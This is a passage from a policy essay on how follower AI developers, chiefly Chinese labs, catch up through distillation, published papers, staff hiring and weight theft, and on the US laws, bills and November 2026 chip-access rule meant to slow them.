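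One anonymous person who said "partly" is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released three days before the report. That increase alone could cause delays. An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain all of a delay that was already apparent that month. But Reuters' source expects the rule to push the release into 2027, and from then on the effects of the two measures will be difficult to separate.

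The report about Moonshot is more informative because it describes how the company responded to the safeguards. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. This report also rests on one anonymous source, and none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. If the report is true, the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic were troublesome enough to make Moonshot switch to distilling other companies' models.

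How far the change set Moonshot back depends on how much worse the new teacher models are. Google's three-point deficit on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Moonshot's disadvantage could be smaller, since the strongest teacher does not always produce the best student, or larger, if Google's models are weaker at the skills Moonshot wants.

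Moonshot's published results show no slowdown yet, but it probably collected much of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before the newest safeguards existed. Its next major release will be a better test of them. Even if Google and Meta adopted the same safeguards, Moonshot could still learn from other companies' open-weight models, which it can run on its own machines, where it sees the full reasoning and nobody monitors its requests.

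## Papers, staff, theft and the law

A leader that stopped selling its best models would still lose knowledge through publications, former employees and perhaps theft. It can choose what to publish but has much less control over where its staff work next.

### What companies still publish

OpenAI was much less open about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. Its March 2023 report left out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google later became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategic. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Followers are about three to six months behind on general tests, so a six-month delay withholds a paper for most of the time it would help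 them catch up.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the project changed some questions and added companies between the two years. DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored poorly even though they publish model weights, since a company can do that without describing its training data.

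Chinese developers publish a lot that engineers can use. DeepSeek's papers explain how it reduced the memory a model needs for long texts, how it trained V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, and which approaches to reasoning failed. Moonshot showed that training with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, took about half as much computing as training with the usual method. Keller Jordan and others developed Muon while taking part in the public speed competition that later supplied the tasks for the speedrunning benchmark. Ai2 goes further and publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models.

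Leaders can also read all of this and skip the failed approaches, but they publish so little that outsiders can't tell how often they do. In Muon's case, OpenAI hired Jordan.

Chinese companies may not keep offering such generous licence terms. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

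### People who change employers

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so a researcher can leave one laboratory and immediately join a rival. Its courts also won't block a move merely because the new job would tempt someone to use the old employer's secrets. Employers in some other places can delay such moves. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, and Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years.

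The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's rule against non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology cluster around Boston. Better evidence comes from Michigan, which began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed jobs less often, especially those who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

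Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on GPT-4 and o1, and Sam Altman said it had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Ten such bonuses would cost $1 billion, a fifth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The offers suggest how much a follower will pay for people who know which experiments failed and have the know-how that papers leave out, though the money was also for future work, not just for OpenAI's secrets.

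Departing employees may use their general skill but not their employer's files or specific secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a revised one. xAI had described misconduct by some of its former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged it or used what they took.

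By that reasoning, a company can act quickly against someone who copies files, but it can't easily stop a competitor from hiring a whole team. Proving that the competitor used a secret is even harder when the secret is a list of things that don't work.

### Stolen files

Most known thefts and leaks have not involved a leader's best model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models.

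Stealing weights means moving a very large file without anyone noticing. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send in a little over two hours. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so a thief would need much longer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to attack such systems, including bribing staff.

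In the search model from the section on economic theory, a leader expects to spend $850 million. What a follower then has to spend depends on what it obtains:

| What the follower obtains | What it still pays for | Cost ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | Reimplementation and final run | 60 | 0.07 |
| Working training code | Final run | 50 | 0.06 |
| Published method and distilled answers | Reimplementation and a final run four times cheaper | 22.5 | 0.03 |
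| Weights | Nothing before release | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out the cost of the theft and of the teacher's answers. Stolen code saves little here because reimplementing the method costs only $10 million. If reimplementing it cost $150 million, stolen code would lower the ratio from 0.24 to 0.06.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, whereas distillation passes only some of them to a student model. The thief can also read the model's hidden reasoning and train away its safeguards. But the weights don't show how to build the next model, and the stolen one will be out of date within months. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or use the stolen model as a teacher, with full access to its probabilities.

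### The law on distillation

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters reports, but a company that uses false accounts to distil a competitor's model may still break a contract or a law against hacking. Courts have heard few cases that apply these rules to AI models.

Copyright is poorly suited to stopping rivals from training on a model's answers, for three reasons. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and writing a prompt usually isn't enough to make a customer the author of the answer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, so the companies would be suing over rights they had given away. Finally, copyright protects an answer's wording but not the method behind it, which is mostly what a student model needs.

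The leaders' own defence makes such a claim awkward. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted Anthropic's argument that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. To make the claim, Anthropic would have to explain why Claude's answers deserve more protection than a novel. Four months earlier another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries in order to compete with it. That ruling would help a leader sue a competitor, but human editors wrote the summaries, whereas a model writes its own answers, and Ross appealed.

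Leaders therefore rely on their terms of service, which forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train competing models. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that these terms offer much protection. They argue that copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its outputs, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. Federal copyright law also overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A judge used that principle in 2024 to reject X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to do worse in court than clauses against harmful uses.

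The best reply comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a customer bought a database of phone listings, which copyright did not protect, and resold its contents even though the licence forbade this. The appeals court enforced the licence because a contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. US courts in different regions disagree about how far that reasoning goes, so a leader's chances may depend on where it sues.

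Even a leader that wins its case may gain little. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. A reseller that did agree may be a shell company with no assets. The distiller has usually paid for its tokens, so the leader has to prove a further loss, such as sales lost to the student model, and then collect the money from a company in China.

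Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed an agreement, if they knew or should have known that someone obtained the secret improperly. But it expressly allows reverse engineering, and an answer that any customer can buy is hardly a secret. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify, because the leader tries to conceal them. A leader could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor's program collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

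The federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, so breaking a rule about how to use the answers probably doesn't violate it. Returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook warned it in writing and tried to block it. A Chinese developer that replaces its banned accounts with new false ones looks similar, and one that uses stolen credentials faces greater legal risk.

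The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a policy institute, thinks these laws are unlikely to stop coordinated campaigns with state backing. The obstacle is mostly practical, because an American court can't readily punish a company that keeps its staff and money abroad. Governments can instead deny such a company goods and access to their markets.

### Bills and blacklists

The main bill on the subject is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models, and the firms that sell them false accounts. The department would publish a list of the extractors. The president could freeze the property of companies in either group, and a committee of government agencies would vote on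 whether to add them to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply anyone on that list.

In the version Huizenga introduced, the vote covers only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete. The vote is due 30 days after the assessment is due, so the first vote might cover almost no attacks. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 could still lead to sanctions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which lists passage by the House as pending. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the bill would require about $35 million in spending through 2031. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A narrower bipartisan bill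 from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The US government can add companies to the Entity List without a new law, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends considering this. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, under its earlier name, Zhipu. It still built GLM-5.3 and, by Anthropic's count, took 3.4 million exchanges from Claude, so a listing doesn't stop a determined follower, though it may make chips more expensive.

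Negotiations with China also affect such decisions. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, the United States suspended for a year its rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China suspended its newest controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Listing Alibaba would have put far more trade at risk than listing Zhipu did.

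Anthropic gives the most ambitious estimate of what stopping distillation could achieve. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said in July that American models were six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That would mean distillation had halved the lag. The rough calculation in the section on lags put a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and no copying about eleven months behind, so Chhabra's figure is not absurd. But Anthropic wants tighter controls and has published no calculation to support the figure. Papers, hiring and the followers' own research could also explain part of the gain he attributes to distillation.

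### The chip rule of November 2026

A follower still has to train its own model, so limiting its access to chips limits imitation as well as discovery, and chips are easier to track than ideas.

American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, 2026), but those companies could rent chips in someone else's data centre. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one.

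A chip's processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a rating of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million hours on chips with the same rating, and scaling from that gives a rough idea of what a cluster just under the threshold can do:

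| Task | Arithmetic operations | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples | 2 × 10^21 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| Training GPT-5 | about 6 × 10^25 | 8 years |

The threshold is low enough to obstruct the pretraining of a leading model, but it does not stop a company from fine-tuning an existing open-weight model on distilled answers. Large RL runs and the experiments followers still need fall between these two cases.

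Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt there if their suppliers file reports. Systems for recommending products or posts are exempt too (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule formally abolishes a Biden-era export category for model weights, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

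How much the rule slows followers depends on the chips they can use instead. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be equivalent to about a million H100s, assuming each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and keep serving customers from abroad. It also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that the rule has delayed or cancelled, though that doesn't mean any models were cancelled.

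If the rule halved the computing available to a follower, the follower would end up about three and a half months further behind, assuming effective computing grows 11.2-fold a year (see the section on lags). It would also have more reason to copy. If scarcity tripled a follower's costs in the search model, the cost of copying with the leader's method would rise from $60 million to $180 million, but the cost of discovering the result alone would rise from $850 million to $2.55 billion. FDD Action (2026), which supports H.R. 8283, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls for much the same reason.

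Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. They would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track exported chips, restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and put limits on remote access into law. In January, by contrast, the government had agreed to consider sales of the older H200 to China case by case.

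### The case against restriction

Some objections concern drafting. H.R. 8283 as introduced counts training a model on a closed model's outputs as an attack if it involves a false account or merely breaks terms that forbid such training. Those terms are private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, and to protect open-source and safety research. These changes are sensible because the government would otherwise rely heavily on evidence from the accused companies' competitors, and the bill could target a foreign academic who trained a small model on Claude's answers to study how it behaves.

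Henderson and Lemley's broader argument is about competition. They say that a leader that can forbid anyone to learn from its answers gets something close to copyright over material that Congress chose not to protect, and can use it against American start-ups as easily as against Alibaba. They would prefer Congress to define harmful uses itself. H.R. 8283 partly follows that advice by targeting only foreign companies, but it still lets each leader decide which training is forbidden. Leaders themselves learned from other people's writing without asking, and Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, notes that ownership of the data in AI systems is still contested.

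Customers would bear the cost of some of the restrictions. The companies that the two House committees questioned about Chinese models included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. A bill introduced in October would bar federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models. The Senate's version of the defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Both measures would reduce what a follower can earn from copying, without making copying itself more expensive. They would also penalise American companies that lawfully build on Kimi's public weights.

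Supporters answer that cheap models are not worth having if they leave the United States dependent on China, or if distillation copies a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The second worry supports restricting certain abilities more than it supports protecting a leader's whole product. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has suggested that companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to act. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that its combined measures had cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. If that result holds up, there is less need for a new law.

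China can also retaliate. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and its earlier controls on rare earths showed that it could disrupt those supply chains too. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, and the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. Chip controls also guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers that would otherwise have to compete with Nvidia. The House committees report that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. That would hurt the American businesses that use them and end some of the free research that American developers now get in return.
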